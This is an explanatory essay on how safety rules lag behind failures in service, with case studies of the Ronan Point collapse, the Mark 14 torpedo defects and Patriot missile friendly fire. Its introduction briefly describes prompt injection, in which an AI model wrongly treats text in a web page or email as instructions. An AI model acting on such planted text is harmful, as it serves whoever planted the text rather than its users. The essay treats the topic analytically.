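# How safety standards lag behind the observed failures of deployed systems

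## What safety standards are and how their delay is measured

A safety standard is a written rule on how people must design, test or use a system for it to be acceptably safe. The term covers building codes, aviation regulations, technical standards and military manuals. Many of these rules were written or changed in response to accidents. A system goes into service, it fails in a way its designers had not expected, investigators work out why, and a minister, regulator or committee changes the rules. That last step has come within days in some cases and after decades in others. The delay matters because the system usually stays in use in the meantime.

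The same sequence has begun with artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from instructions that programmers wrote line by line. The best-known models, such as those used in chatbots, reply to text with text. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction. It might read a mailbox, fill in a web form, or write and run code. Both have failures of their own, such as prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a web page or an email as instructions.

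### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

Military doctrine is an armed force's official guidance on how to fight and use its equipment. The force's own officers and staff write it, and it leaves room for judgment. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the doctrine shared by all US services is official advice, and the commander's judgment comes first in every situation. A lesson can therefore enter doctrine without changing what a particular unit does.

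Building rules tend to come in two layers. In Britain, a minister makes the building regulations, which are law, and the British Standards Institution publishes codes of practice, which are not legally binding. Nicholas Ridley, a member of Parliament and civil engineer, explained in a March 1970 parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1970) that the regulation sets out what a building must withstand, and the code supplies the loads and methods of calculation. An engineer who follows the code is "deemed to satisfy" the regulation, but may choose to meet it some other way instead. Ridley defended this arrangement by arguing that a compulsory design method would be out of date within months. In the United States, states and cities usually adopt a model code from a private body, so the date of a rule can differ from one city to the next.

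Aviation regulations are also law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes them. It can also issue airworthiness directives, which are narrower and faster. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), these are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. eCFR's *§ 39.11 What actions do airworthiness directives require?* lists what they may require, including inspections, repairs and limits on how crews operate the aircraft. Unlike many rules for new designs, directives apply to aircraft already flying.

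Committees of engineers from companies, public agencies and universities write consensus technical standards. Contreras (2019) quotes the American statute that defines the procedure by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals process and consensus. Each requirement takes time and makes it harder for one company to write the rules for its rivals. The resulting standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. In European law, harmonised standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. Once the authorities have officially cited one, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

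A company safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for testing, securing and releasing its models. The developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can rewrite the rules at any time unless a law or contract prevents it. Company frameworks can therefore be tightened or loosened faster than any other kind of safety standard.

### Failure modes and the five dates

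A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as brakes losing their grip on a long descent. One failure mode can cause many accidents. Rules deal with failure modes, and when a rule is slow to arrive, most of the harm comes from later accidents that repeat a failure mode people already understood.

Five dates mark the way from failure to rule:

1. First failure in service: the failure mode first appears outside testing, whether or not anyone recognises it.
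2. Cause known: investigators have explained it to those who could act.
3. Remedy recommended: a body with some standing has proposed a specific change.
4. Rule adopted: the authority responsible has signed or published the new text.
5. Rule in force across the systems in use: existing systems meet the rule too, because their owners have changed them or taken them out of service.

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and a figure for it means little unless the reader knows which two. Retrofit is the work of changing systems already in use to meet a newer rule. It happens between the rule's adoption and the date the rule is in force across those systems, and it often takes up most of the lag, as the case of a London tower block shows.

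### Ronan Point, 1968 to 2025

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of council flats in Newham, east London. It was built using large panel system construction, in which factory-made concrete slabs carry the load without a separate frame. On 16 May 1968, about two months after the first residents moved in, gas exploded in a flat on the 18th floor and blew out part of an outer wall. The flats above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building. According to Apps and Brack in *The LPS files*, four people were killed at once and a fifth died later in hospital.

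The government appointed a tribunal of inquiry the next day. The tribunal signed its report on 14 October, and the housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, published it on 6 November. In his statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1968), Greenwood accepted the tribunal's finding that the explosion had started the collapse, but that the building's response to it was inherent in the design. The tribunal called this kind of failure "progressive collapse", in which one part gives way and the rest follows piece by piece. It recommended steel ties at the joints and a layout that gives the load another path if one support fails. It also called for revised building regulations, an appraisal of every existing panel block over six storeys, with strengthening where necessary, and no gas in the weak blocks until that work was complete.

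Greenwood's ministry proposed an amendment to the regulations in May 1969 (Hansard, 1969). The amendment is dated 28 January 1970, and Greenwood confirmed in a written answer that it came into operation on 1 April (Hansard, 1970).

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First failure in service | 16 May 1968 | – |
| Cause known and remedy recommended | 14 October 1968 | 151 days |
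| Rule adopted | 28 January 1970 | 471 days |
| Rule in force for new buildings | 1 April 1970 | 63 days |
| Rule in force across existing blocks | Incomplete in early 2025 | More than 54 years |

The binding rule for new buildings came 685 days after the collapse, a little under 23 months. More than two thirds of that time fell between the report and the amendment. Austen Albu, the member who moved to annul the amendment in March 1970, blamed a split between two ministries, because one had legal responsibility for building safety and the other had the engineers. Reginald Freeson, who answered for the government, blamed the need to consult what seemed to be hundreds of organisations, many of which disagreed with one another. Some wanted the rule to start at seven storeys and others at fewer than five. Both explanations are plausible, and the consultation was necessary. The delay also did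 less harm than the table suggests, because the ministry had issued advice on the design of new blocks in November 1968.

Acting quickly also caused problems. In August 1968, before the tribunal had reported, the ministry advised councils to cut off the gas in blocks that looked vulnerable, which it thought numbered about 50. By November the tribunal had shown that fire or wind might also start a collapse, and Greenwood expected to appraise as many as 200 blocks. The amendment required a structural member to resist a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch if its loss would cause too much damage. Ridley complained that civil servants had chosen the figure arbitrarily. Freeson replied that it was the only basis available, because the research that might have supplied a better one did not yet exist. Ridley had wanted the law to state the aim and leave the numbers to codes, which is roughly what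 today's regulation does. Designing Buildings' *Disproportionate collapse* quotes the regulation as requiring that an accident not cause a collapse out of proportion to its cause.

The amendment did nothing for people who already lived in panel blocks, because it covered only new buildings of five storeys and over and exempted those already under construction. Owners of existing blocks had only the ministry's advice and a grant of 40 per cent, later 50 per cent, of the cost. Some councils acted quickly, but others were slower. Building's *Council evacuates 1430 families, or 6000 people, to fortify 29 blocks* records that Newham and the Greater London Council decided in November 1968 to clear 29 blocks for strengthening. Freeson told Parliament in December 1969 (Hansard, 1969) that he still lacked full information from structural surveys by 110 councils. Apps and Brack write that many councils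 did nothing in the 1970s, when money was short and central government provided little oversight.

A later minister conceded in Hansard (1984) that, as far as anyone could establish, the ministry had never asked councils to report what they had done to each block. It therefore had little way of knowing whether the work had been done. The consequences emerged in 2017 on the Ledbury Estate in south London, where the council had believed for years that earlier owners or engineers had strengthened its four towers after Ronan Point. Inside Housing's *Gas explosion at Ledbury blocks could cause disproportionate collapse* reported that this belief was mistaken. Arup (2017) recommended strengthening the towers and noted that turning off the piped gas had removed the main risk. In a letter to councils that August, Finkelstein (2017), writing for the government, said that any records of such work were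 probably held locally.

The best count so far comes from the Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Inside Housing's *Revealed* obtained the regulator's figures in early 2025. They show 740 tall panel blocks in England, of which 350 still had piped gas. Of those 350, 202 had no record of strengthening, though some may have been strengthened without a record. According to Apps and Brack, no panel block in Britain has had another fatal collapse since 1968. But more than 56 years after the tribunal's recommendation, nobody could say that owners had carried it out.

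Britain's delay in acting on Ronan Point could fairly be measured as about three months (to the advice on gas), 20 months (to the amendment) or 56 years and counting (for the existing blocks).

The earlier dates are also uncertain. The tribunal blamed the collapse on the design and ruled out faulty workmanship. In 1984 engineers opened some of Ronan Point's joints and found voids in the mortar and concrete, which suggests that the workmanship had been poor as well. If so, the cause was only partly known in October 1968. Apps and Brack found an earlier warning, a two-page report by a technician from the government's Building Research Station, who visited a similar block under construction in Rugby on 28 February 1964 and saw four or five inadequate joints on a single floor. The report never reached ministers. Counting from that visit would add more than four years to every delay measured from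 the collapse. The five dates start from failures in service because failures are easier to date consistently than warnings, and because a warning that looks decisive afterwards may have been one of many at the time. Starting from failures understates how early somebody knew of a problem.

### The cost-benefit test

Cost is one of the most common reasons officials give for delaying or rejecting a rule. Many governments require a cost-benefit test, in which a rule's expected benefits, including lives saved, must justify its cost. Analysts estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent over some period and multiply by a standard value per life, usually derived from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. They add the value of avoided injuries and damage, subtract the rule's cost, and convert future sums into today's money. The summary sheet of a British assessment, such as DLUHC's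 *Affirmative and negative Regulations under Part 4 of the Building Safety Act* (2023), has boxes for the net value to society, the net value to business and the yearly cost to business.

In an invented example, a device costs £10,000 per vehicle, goes into 5,000 vehicles and saves four lives, each valued at £10 million. A rule requiring it would bring £40 million in benefits for £50 million in costs, so it fails the cost-benefit test. If another accident leads analysts to expect the device to save six lives instead of four, the benefits rise to £60 million and the same rule passes. A known remedy can therefore be delayed until more people die, even if everyone has acted reasonably by the terms of the test.

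Albu made an argument of this kind against the 1970 amendment, citing an estimate that it would cost the country £18 million to £20 million. He was sure that the same money would save far more lives elsewhere, such as in the Health Service. Freeson answered that the extra cost would be negligible if architects allowed for the rule from the first sketch, and he suspected that the larger figure came from the cost of strengthening existing blocks. If he was right, Albu's figure was for retrofits, while his own claim was about new designs. A requirement that costs almost nothing in a new design can be very expensive as a retrofit, so the test can favour a rule for new systems and count against the same rule for old ones. *Building safety round-up* (Apps, 2025) reported that Brighton and Hove's council would demolish eight panel blocks because of the cost of strengthening them.

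### What nine cases can and cannot show

Six of the nine cases that follow are historical: an American torpedo of the Second World War, the Patriot air-defence missile, cockpit displays of nearby air traffic, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, combustible cladding on British buildings, and welded steel frames in Californian earthquakes. The other three concern AI: prompt injection, chatbots and self-harm, and AI agents under European law. All nine are included because their records are good enough to date most of the steps and because their causes of delay differ. They are useful for seeing how delays arise, but they cannot show how common long delays are, because good records tend to exist where a disaster led to a public inquiry or a court case. A fault that a manufacturer and a regulator fixed within a month may leave little more than a notice. An estimate of the usual delay would have to start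 from a count of ordinary rule-makings, most of which did not follow a disaster.

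## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1938 to 1943

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines for most of the Second World War. It weighed about 3,000 pounds, cost more than $10,000 and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. Crews set its running depth before firing, and it could explode against a ship's side or beneath the keel, where warships had no armour. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed, built and tested the torpedo at its station in Newport, Rhode Island. The same Bureau decided whether crews' complaints were valid, an arrangement that recurs in several later cases.

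The Mark 14 had three defects when the United States entered the war in December 1941. It ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting. Its magnetic exploder, which was meant to fire the warhead beneath the keel, often fired early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit. The Navy did not correct all three until the autumn of 1943. Most of that delay came before the Bureau accepted that anything was wrong, whereas at Ronan Point the tribunal explained the collapse within five months and most of the delay came afterwards.

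### A recorder with the same error as the depth gear

Water pressure rises with depth, so a torpedo can hold its depth by measuring the pressure and moving its horizontal rudders until the reading matches the setting. But water flowing along a moving hull changes the pressure on its skin. According to a technical history from the Naval Submarine League, the pressure at the nose is too high by the equivalent of 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Over parts of the tapering tail, it is too low. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it is almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

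Newport's designers had moved the depth gear from the front of the torpedo to the tail, nearer the rudders, where the flow of water past the torpedo made the measured pressure too low. If this lowered the depth reading by 10 feet, a torpedo set for 10 feet would run at 20.

Newport checked running depth with a depth and roll recorder in the test head, which also worked by water pressure. The flow lowered the pressure there by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor, so in the example the recorder too would have read 10 feet. Comparing the two instruments could reveal only faults they did not share. Testing the recorder in a tank would not have revealed the error either, because it disappeared in still water.

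Newport also tested a lighter torpedo than the one crews fired in battle. According to the Bureau's official history (ibiblio, *Torpedoes*), practice torpedoes carried a liquid-filled exercise head and expelled the liquid at the end of the run, so that they would float and crews could recover them. For years this head closely matched the real warhead. Then the Bureau began adding more explosive to the warhead, which made live torpedoes nose-heavy, and they ran deeper still. Newport fired some dummy warheads of the proper weight, but too few to reveal the problem.

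Newport occasionally checked depth without relying on pressure by firing a torpedo through a net and measuring the height of the hole. Nets drift in the slightest current, so the measurements were rough, and Newport discounted them when they disagreed with the recorder. The objection was fair, but the nets were Newport's only independent evidence, and the disagreements deserved more attention than they got. Fleet exercises provided no check either, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either one, and nobody measured how far under they went.

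In 1938 a group of destroyers at battle practice off Coronado, California, found that half their torpedoes malfunctioned. Many surfaced in 90 feet of water with mud on their exercise heads, so they had clearly hit the bottom. After a heated exchange of letters, the Bureau sent a torpedo officer, who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud. These were destroyer torpedoes fired in practice, so the incident does not count as the Mark 14's first failure in service. It was still a good opportunity to question Newport's depth measurements more than three years before the war.

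### The notice of 1 August 1942

The Bureau could act quickly on a depth error. Tests in 1941 showed that the Mark 10, an older torpedo still used in some submarines, ran four feet deeper than set. It had been in service since 1915, so the error may have gone unnoticed for a quarter of a century. On 5 January 1942, 29 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bureau sent the fleet a correction without waiting to fix the cause. Crews allowed for the extra four feet, which resolved the problem.

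Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 also ran four feet deeper than set, but according to the Naval Submarine League's technical history, nobody told the submarine commands. Meanwhile, submarine captains were missing their targets. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes how the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941, the last four from a textbook position, and hit nothing.

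In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate. The team blamed poor maintenance, poor training and captains who lacked aggression, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). A staff officer who was present recalled that the visiting expert set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during a drill, found no fault in the crews' procedures, and blamed them anyway. This is one side's recollection of a bitter quarrel, but it is clearer that the team ran no new tests of the torpedo.

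Newport ran more depth tests in February and March on the orders of the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy. They again showed an error of four feet, and the Bureau notified all submarine forces on 29 April. Its figure was less than half the true error, and the light test heads it blamed were only part of the cause.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific that May, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran. He had a fishing net hung in the bay at Albany, Western Australia, and on 20 June the submarine *Skipjack* fired at it from 850 yards. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, two torpedoes set for 10 feet went through the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero went through at 11. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes correctly. On 18 July, according to WW2DB, the submarine *Saury*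 fired four more set for 10 feet. One missed the net and the other three went through at 21 feet. Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's commander-in-chief, then ordered the Bureau to repeat the tests, and on 1 August it officially announced that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep.

The Bureau still did not know why the torpedo ran deep, but crews could correct for it by subtracting 10 feet from the depth setting. Kits for a permanent alteration followed in late 1942. The full repair moved the pressure port inside the flooded middle of the torpedo, where the water flow hardly affected it, and began to reach service in the second half of 1943.

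Cox estimates that submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, by the time of the first net test. One captain, "Red" Coe, complained in a patrol report quoted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia that he had travelled 8,500 miles to learn something the Navy could have found out "any morning within a few miles of a torpedo station".

### The magnetic exploder

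The Mark 6 exploder, which the Bureau began developing in 1922, detected the distortion that a ship's iron causes in the Earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo approached, the changing field induced a voltage in a coil, and vacuum tubes amplified the voltage to release the firing pin. In May 1926 a torpedo with the new exploder sank a submarine hulk. According to the official history on ibiblio, the first shot sank it, but Matthews counts two live shots, one of which failed. The Bureau made no more destructive tests of the magnetic exploder before the war.

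The magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the Earth's field dips steeply, as it does at Newport, a ship produces the sharpest changes close to its keel. Near the magnetic equator the distortion spreads out sideways, and the exploder could fire as much as 50 feet short of the hull. Newport did most of its testing at a single magnetic latitude. Secrecy also kept the fleet from checking the exploder. Until 1941 the fleet carried a dummy version and did not know that the real one existed. In 1939, after unexplained early explosions at Newport, a visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and reported that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were not enough.

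Deep running hid much of this at first. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes 10 feet below the keel. The depth error made them pass about 20 feet below it, often too far for the exploder to work or for an explosion to do much damage. Sometimes a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath and the magnetic exploder set it off, so the faults cancelled out. After August 1942 torpedoes ran shallower, entered the ship's magnetic field before reaching the hull, and exploded early more often. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope, which made the rate hard to establish. Submariners put it at about 10 per cent of shots, and the Bureau at no more than 2 per cent.

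On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from less than 900 yards. Her crew heard seven explosions, but the torpedoes had gone off early and did only minor damage. Later that month, according to a second Naval Submarine League article, the Bureau conceded that the exploder tended to fire early at depth settings of 12 feet or less, and recommended contact shots instead. In May it proposed arming the exploder after 700 yards instead of 450. King refused because that would have ruled out the close attacks that gave captains their best chance of hitting. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disable the magnetic feature, and the next day the Bureau asked him why. (The official history dates the order to July, but most other accounts give June.)

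Nimitz's order did not cover the Southwest Pacific, which was outside his command. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped design the exploder two decades earlier, had succeeded Lockwood there. He kept the magnetic feature in use, by most accounts until March 1944. *Sargo*'s captain had disabled the feature on his own initiative in December 1941 and got into trouble for it.

### The contact exploder

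With the magnetic feature off, torpedoes had to explode on hitting the hull, and many failed to. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* found the 19,262-ton tanker *Tonan Maru No. 3* without an escort. Her captain, Lawrence Daspit, fired six torpedoes at a slant and stopped the ship. He then moved to an ideal position, 875 yards away and square to the target, and fired nine more, none of which exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for inspection.

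Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, found nothing wrong with the torpedo. At the end of August he had live torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. Two exploded, but the third did not. His men recovered the dud and found that the firing pin had moved but had struck the primer cap too weakly to set it off. They then filled warheads with concrete, fitted them with exploders and dropped them from a crane onto a steel plate 90 feet below. The warheads hit the plate at about 45 knots, close to the Mark 14's speed. Seven out of ten exploders failed when the plate was flat, but they worked every time when the men tilted it to imitate a glancing hit.

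The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. A square hit slowed the torpedo at about 500 g, which pressed the pin against its guides with about 190 pounds of friction. The same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46 knots the forces were nearly twice as large. Nobody at Newport had tested the exploder realistically at that speed. Newport had encountered the friction problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later increases in speed cancelled the benefit.

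Lockwood's workshops made lighter pins, which produced less friction. On 30 September the submarine *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 corrected torpedoes, and by mid-October there were enough new pins for every submarine leaving the base. The Bureau had reached the same diagnosis by firing at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. It had favoured a stronger spring, but it adopted the lighter pin and used both.

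| Defect | Decisive evidence | Correction issued | Days from evidence to correction | Days from US entry into the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep running | 20 June 1942 | 1 August 1942 | 42 | 237 |
| Magnetic exploder | No single test | 24 June 1943 | – | 564 |
| Contact exploder | 24 July 1943 | 30 September 1943 | 68 | 662 |

Corrections took weeks once somebody had run a direct test or brought back results as clear as *Tinosa*'s. The last column is somewhat unfair to the Bureau because the earlier defects hid the later ones, and nobody could learn whether a contact exploder worked from a torpedo that passed under its target.

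### The Bureau's defence

The Bureau argued, correctly, that reports from the fleet contradicted each other. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported more than 600 hits and only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains claimed hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters. Submarines made about 40 per cent of their attacks from periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see the result. Officials in Washington who read these figures might reasonably have suspected the crews rather than the torpedo.

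The Bureau also judged that the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes, even before it corrected the depth error. This claim is weaker because it relied on the same reports. According to the official history on ibiblio, the hit figures were inaccurate. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that submarines in the Pacific claimed 211 ships sunk in 1942, but Japanese records later showed only 109. Outperforming German torpedoes would also have proved little, since they had entered the war with almost the same three defects, over which the German navy court-martialled four senior officers.

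Lack of money was a better excuse for the lack of testing before the war than for the delay during it. A torpedo cost about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and Newport could not afford to destroy many, but firing practice torpedoes through a net destroyed very little. *Damn the torpedoes*, a Montana State University study, argues that the Bureau's denial was inevitable and that theories of how people construct knowledge can predict each of its responses. That seems too strong, because the Bureau had corrected the Mark 10 within a month of entering the war and had brought outside firms into its equally secret work on gunnery computers.

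Blandy was more critical of the Bureau than most of its defenders were. In 1943 he wrote to Newport that much of the testing under way should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He directed that no torpedo device should become standard until it had passed tests under conditions as close as possible to battle.

The fleet's written doctrine was more cautious. Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet's *Current Doctrine Submarines*, issued in February 1944, lists depth settings for older exploders by type of target, but for the Mark 6 it refers captains to their commander's latest instructions. This kept a fast-changing figure out of a printed manual, much as Ridley later wanted to keep design methods out of building law. In the summer of 1943, captains had tried to hit targets at a slant to avoid duds. They no longer needed to once the new pins were in service, and the manual recommended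 a 90-degree track as the best for hitting.

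## The Patriot missile system and doctrine on automated weapons, 1991 to 2026

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Over the decade before 2003, however, it came to rely on that mode. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army had moved away from guidance that was sound at the start, whereas the Navy began with a false belief about the Mark 14 torpedo and eventually corrected it.

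Much of the public record comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley had warned the Army in advance, so he has a stake in the account he gives in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). But the Army's own board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made similar criticisms.

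### Two modes and a borrowed logic

In both of Patriot's modes, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

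Automatic mode changes the crew's job to supervisory control, in which a machine acts and a human watches and may intervene. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a contradiction in which designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. That person may have to stay alert through uneventful hours and then make sense of the situation in seconds. People do this badly, as Boeing found after assuming that 737 MAX pilots would react quickly to a fault. Patriot's automatic mode made the job harder because it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

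One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would be that high, and a single missed warhead could destroy a city, so it made sense to let a computer fire with little human involvement. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles all fly and are easier to confuse.

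The number of friendly aircraft a system targets depends on the air traffic around it as well as its accuracy. Suppose a computer identifies every enemy missile but also misidentifies one in a thousand friendly aircraft as a missile. If ten missiles arrive and no aircraft are nearby, it makes no mistakes. If ten missiles arrive while 5,000 friendly flights cross the area, it will, with the same accuracy, target about five friendly aircraft, a third of its targets.

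Hawley calls such logic "brittle", meaning it handles clear cases well but is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. Patriot had an automatic mode anyway because Safeguard's logic was available and a mostly automatic defence might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Some people in the Army had wanted to use Patriot in automatic mode by default. Studies that Hawley worked on before 1984 supported the case against using that mode for ordinary air threats, and the guidance in place when the Army first fielded Patriot also recommended against it.

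The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. From 1988 the Army had upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and Iraq fired Scuds, a crude missile of that type. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Experts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army came home very confident in it. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley describes a change in what commanders expected and what crews learned, but cites no document that withdrew the 1984 guidance.

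In 1992, while working on another air defence project, Hawley read the existing research on people and automation and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged caution on the people who developed Patriot and its training, but did not persuade them, and he set out his case in a paper called *The Human Side of Automation*. The laboratory did not publish a version of it until 2005, so few people can have read the warning when it would have been most useful. Meanwhile the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews.

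The Army had other warnings. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on a briefing by the Army's centre for lessons learned. The briefing said past exercises and tests had already shown that crews could not positively identify enough aircraft. Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe.

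### The shoot-downs of March and April 2003

On 23 March 2003 (24 March according to Government Executive), in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which the rules allowed a battery to fire at in self-defence. The Tornado had reportedly missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft, and its identification beacon could not communicate with the air defences. Hawley does not say which mode the battery was using, so the loss is better evidence of an uncaught misclassification than of the dangers of automatic firing.

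Another Patriot misidentified a US F-16 as an enemy and targeted it during the war. The Patriot's crew had left the system in automatic mode so that they could take cover.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this arrangement led to another loss:

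1. Radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the tactical director either did not know or did not remember.
4. The first available launcher fired automatically.
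5. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it and killed the pilot.

The standby arrangement was a fast response, made within ten days of the first loss. But it changed the meaning of an ordinary order, and there was little time during the invasion to train anyone in the new meaning.

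The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, then barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can give permission, so Hawley believed that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky there were no more missiles to shoot down. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

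Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Nine were against ballistic missiles, all successful, and two were against friendly aircraft. The nine successes are a good argument for heavy automation against the targets that need it. The two losses are 18 per cent of the engagements, but this is not Patriot's error rate because it leaves out all the friendly flights that passed safely through the system's coverage.

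### What the Army and its advisers recommended

The lessons-learned briefing appeared within about four months of the Tornado's loss. It recommended operating the systems manually and making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in Army usage usually means batteries cut off from higher command. The briefing was a set of slides meant to spread lessons quickly, and its recommendations were not binding.

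The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". It found that training had emphasised rote drills over critical thinking and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley argued that this was unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

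Major General Michael Vane, who led the air defence branch, wanted to know how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". At his request, an Army Research Laboratory team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. In its report that October, about 19 months after the Tornado's loss, the team recommended that the Army redefine operators' roles to give them meaningful oversight, and reconsider how much expertise the job required. The team traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

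The Defense Science Board agreed in a 2004 report, most of which is secret. The board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach, in which operators control each engagement, and wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises.

This advice suits aircraft better than ballistic missiles. A crew may have time to question whether an aircraft is hostile, but not to approve every shot against a large missile attack. Hawley accepts that such attacks call for near-automatic operation, and that crews who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail. The Army therefore had a fair reason not to ban automatic mode outright.

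### What had changed by 2017

The laboratory worked with the air defence community for five years after its report. The main technical change was a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Hawley gives no date for it, but it existed by February 2011, just under eight years after the first loss.

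Hawley's accounts from 2011 and 2017 credit the Army with several changes and find others missing:

| Area | What the Army changed | What was still missing in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Accepted that the system can be wrong | Full understanding of how Patriot's task differs from Safeguard's |
| Firing decisions | Added Weapon Safe and more oversight of engagements | Ways to influence automatic mode without turning it off |
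| Training content | Added incidents like those of 2003, and how to question a classification | New approaches that advisers had recommended |
| Training time | No substantial change | Enough time for a job this complex |
| Postings | No substantial change | Crews who stay long enough to become proficient |

The Army found it easier to buy equipment than to change how it trained people. The laboratory and the Air Defense School tested a course built on deliberate practice, with expert soldiers as instructors, and it went well. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its courses around this method. Soldiers need several years in one job to develop real expertise, and the Army's personnel system kept reassigning them. Two wars added turnover that the Army could not easily avoid.

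Hawley wanted more emphasis on his own field, but others reached similar conclusions. Commenting on a recent Patriot test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the test script. Nearly 14 years after the Tornado's loss, the Army had made it easier for crews to stop a mistaken launch but had not done enough to help them recognise one.

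### Directive 3000.09 and "positive human control"

In November 2012 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons that applies across the services, and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons under supervisory control, which an operator can override.

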